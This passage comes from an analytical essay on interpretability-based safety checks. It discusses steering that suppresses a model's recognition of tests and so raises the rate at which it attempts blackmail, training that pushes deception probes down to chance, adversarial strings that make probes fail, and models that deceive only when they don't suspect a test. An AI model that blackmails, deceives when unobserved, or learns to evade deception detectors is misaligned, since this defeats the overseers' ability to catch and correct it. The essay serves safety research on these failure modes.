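How to interpret the 8% depends on whether the direction is labeled correctly. If subtracting the direction removed the model's recognition of the test, then 8% is a better estimate of how the model would behave in similar situations outside a test. If it also weakened the model's caution in general, the estimate is too high. Google DeepMind describes telling these cases apart as a core difficulty in studying test recognition, and reports that several steering directions stopped the model mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail. Those directions may have removed the talk about tests but not the recognition,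 or the directions that did produce blackmail may have changed something else as well.

A reassuring result depends more on the label being accurate than an alarming one does. A finding of misbehaviour is still useful if the label is slightly wrong, because it gives people a reason to investigate, and at worst they waste time on an artefact of the steering. If the rate of misbehaviour had stayed at 0%, the team could have concluded that the model was safe only if they knew that it no longer recognised the test at all.

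Anthropic's 2026 use of natural language autoencoders to search for unspoken suspicion also depends on the label, because in two ordinary conversations the search had probably picked up only the topic of testing rather than suspicion.

### Training against a detector

Detectors can fail by accident when the data changes, and training can make them fail systematically. Kumar describes earlier work in which researchers rewarded a model for lowering a probe's score while still giving deceptive answers, and the probe's scores fell to chance. In other work, adding a specially chosen string of characters to the prompt made probes miss almost every case.

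Kumar notes that in the training experiment, the researchers checked only the probe they had trained against. A new probe fitted afterwards might still have found the signal, in which case training would have moved the signal without destroying it. That would help an auditor who keeps one probe out of training, but not a developer who rewards low probe scores and takes them as proof of honesty.

One reader of Gao's post sees this as the main limit on the pragmatic programme. Any team that uses a detector's results to improve a model creates pressure toward models that the detector fails to catch. Choosing between training methods by their scores creates some of this pressure, though less than training on the scores directly. The reader expects ambitious interpretability to resist the pressure better, because people who understood the cause of deception could correct that cause. This remains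 a hope, since no technique has passed Gao's strictest tests.

None of the truth and deception probes described here has passed a test of this kind. The linear probe for harmful intent did keep working on unfamiliar jailbreaks, but those were written to get past the model's refusals, not to fool the probe.

### When a finding carries over

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) accept in *Position* that tests on chosen tasks are useful, but argue that success on a task is weak evidence about new situations unless it rules out other explanations. For example, probes for honesty and obedience might both solve the same proxy task, but only the honesty probe would work on a model that lies without being told to. On this view, the failures of SAE probes on unfamiliar data were predictable, because the training data did not determine which features would carry over.

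If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses requests, researchers can claim only that this happens under the conditions they tested. They can't yet claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change will stop a new jailbreak. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them, and found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported.

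To predict where a finding will hold, they ask which descriptions of a network the evidence can't tell apart. How much this matters depends on the task. Suppose a model has one variable for honesty, a, and another for formality, b, but researchers have only found the mixtures

h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b

A classifier can still recover honesty, because h₁ + h₂ = 2a. But suppose somebody labels h₁ "honesty" and raises it by 1 while holding h₂ fixed. Both a and b rise by 0.5, so honesty rises by only half the intended amount, and the model also becomes more formal.

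According to Joshi and colleagues, classification into two classes can work despite such mixtures. Steering requires a set of directions specific to the concept, although those directions may be mixed with each other. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the individual variables.

To separate honesty from formality, researchers need examples in which one changes without the other. Truth probes improved in a similar way when their training data included negated statements and falsehoods stated on instruction. But researchers can't be sure their examples are varied enough unless they know what else changes along with deception. Joshi and colleagues' mathematical guarantees hold only when the data meets their assumptions, so their approach makes this uncertainty explicit but doesn't remove it.

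### Which tasks need only a signal

Safety teams use labels for many purposes, and the consequences of a wrong label differ greatly between them.

| Task | What the label has to get right | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding accidental patterns in a dataset | It has to suggest where to look | Someone checks the texts and finds nothing |
| Choosing replies for people to review | It has to do better than picking at random | Reviewers waste time and miss some cases |
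| Blocking harmful requests automatically | It has to work on the requests that users actually send, including disguised ones | The system refuses harmless requests or answers harmful ones until someone repairs it |
| Provoking misbehaviour before release | It has to lead to behaviour that people can examine | The team investigates an artefact |
| Concluding that a model does not deceive | Every relevant kind of deception has to raise the score | The developer releases a deceptive model |
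| Rewarding a model for low deception scores | The score has to keep tracking deception while training pushes against it | The model learns to deceive without raising the score |
| Making a concept the model's goal | The concept has to be the intended one, even in extreme cases | A capable system pursues the wrong goal |

The first four tasks need only a signal, because people can check the results in some other way, or at least learn from the errors and repair the detector. For these tasks, the evidence supports the pragmatic programme well. A linear probe or a direction from one pair of prompts can be enough, although the probe needs varied training data.

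The last three need the referent itself, because nobody may notice the error in time to correct it. Wentworth's demand for labels that withstand optimisation applies fully to the last two. A search for deception puts no optimisation pressure on the detector if nobody trains on its results, but the detector still has to cover kinds of deception the researchers have never seen. A team could make the conclusion safer by combining several detectors with ordinary tests of behaviour, provided they don't all fail in the same cases. Three probes trained on instructed lies could easily all miss lies the model tells without instructions.

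Supporters of the pragmatic programme can reply that developers don't have to attempt the last two tasks, because they could keep detectors out of training and use them only for monitoring. One participant in the DeepMind discussion did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought that modest methods could still greatly reduce risk. But developers who monitor a model and decide to release it have usually drawn some conclusion from the absence of alarms. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that tests of behaviour handle badly. One such failure is a model that deceives only when it doesn't suspect a test. The main evidence a developer has about such a model may be that a detector hasn't raised an alarm.
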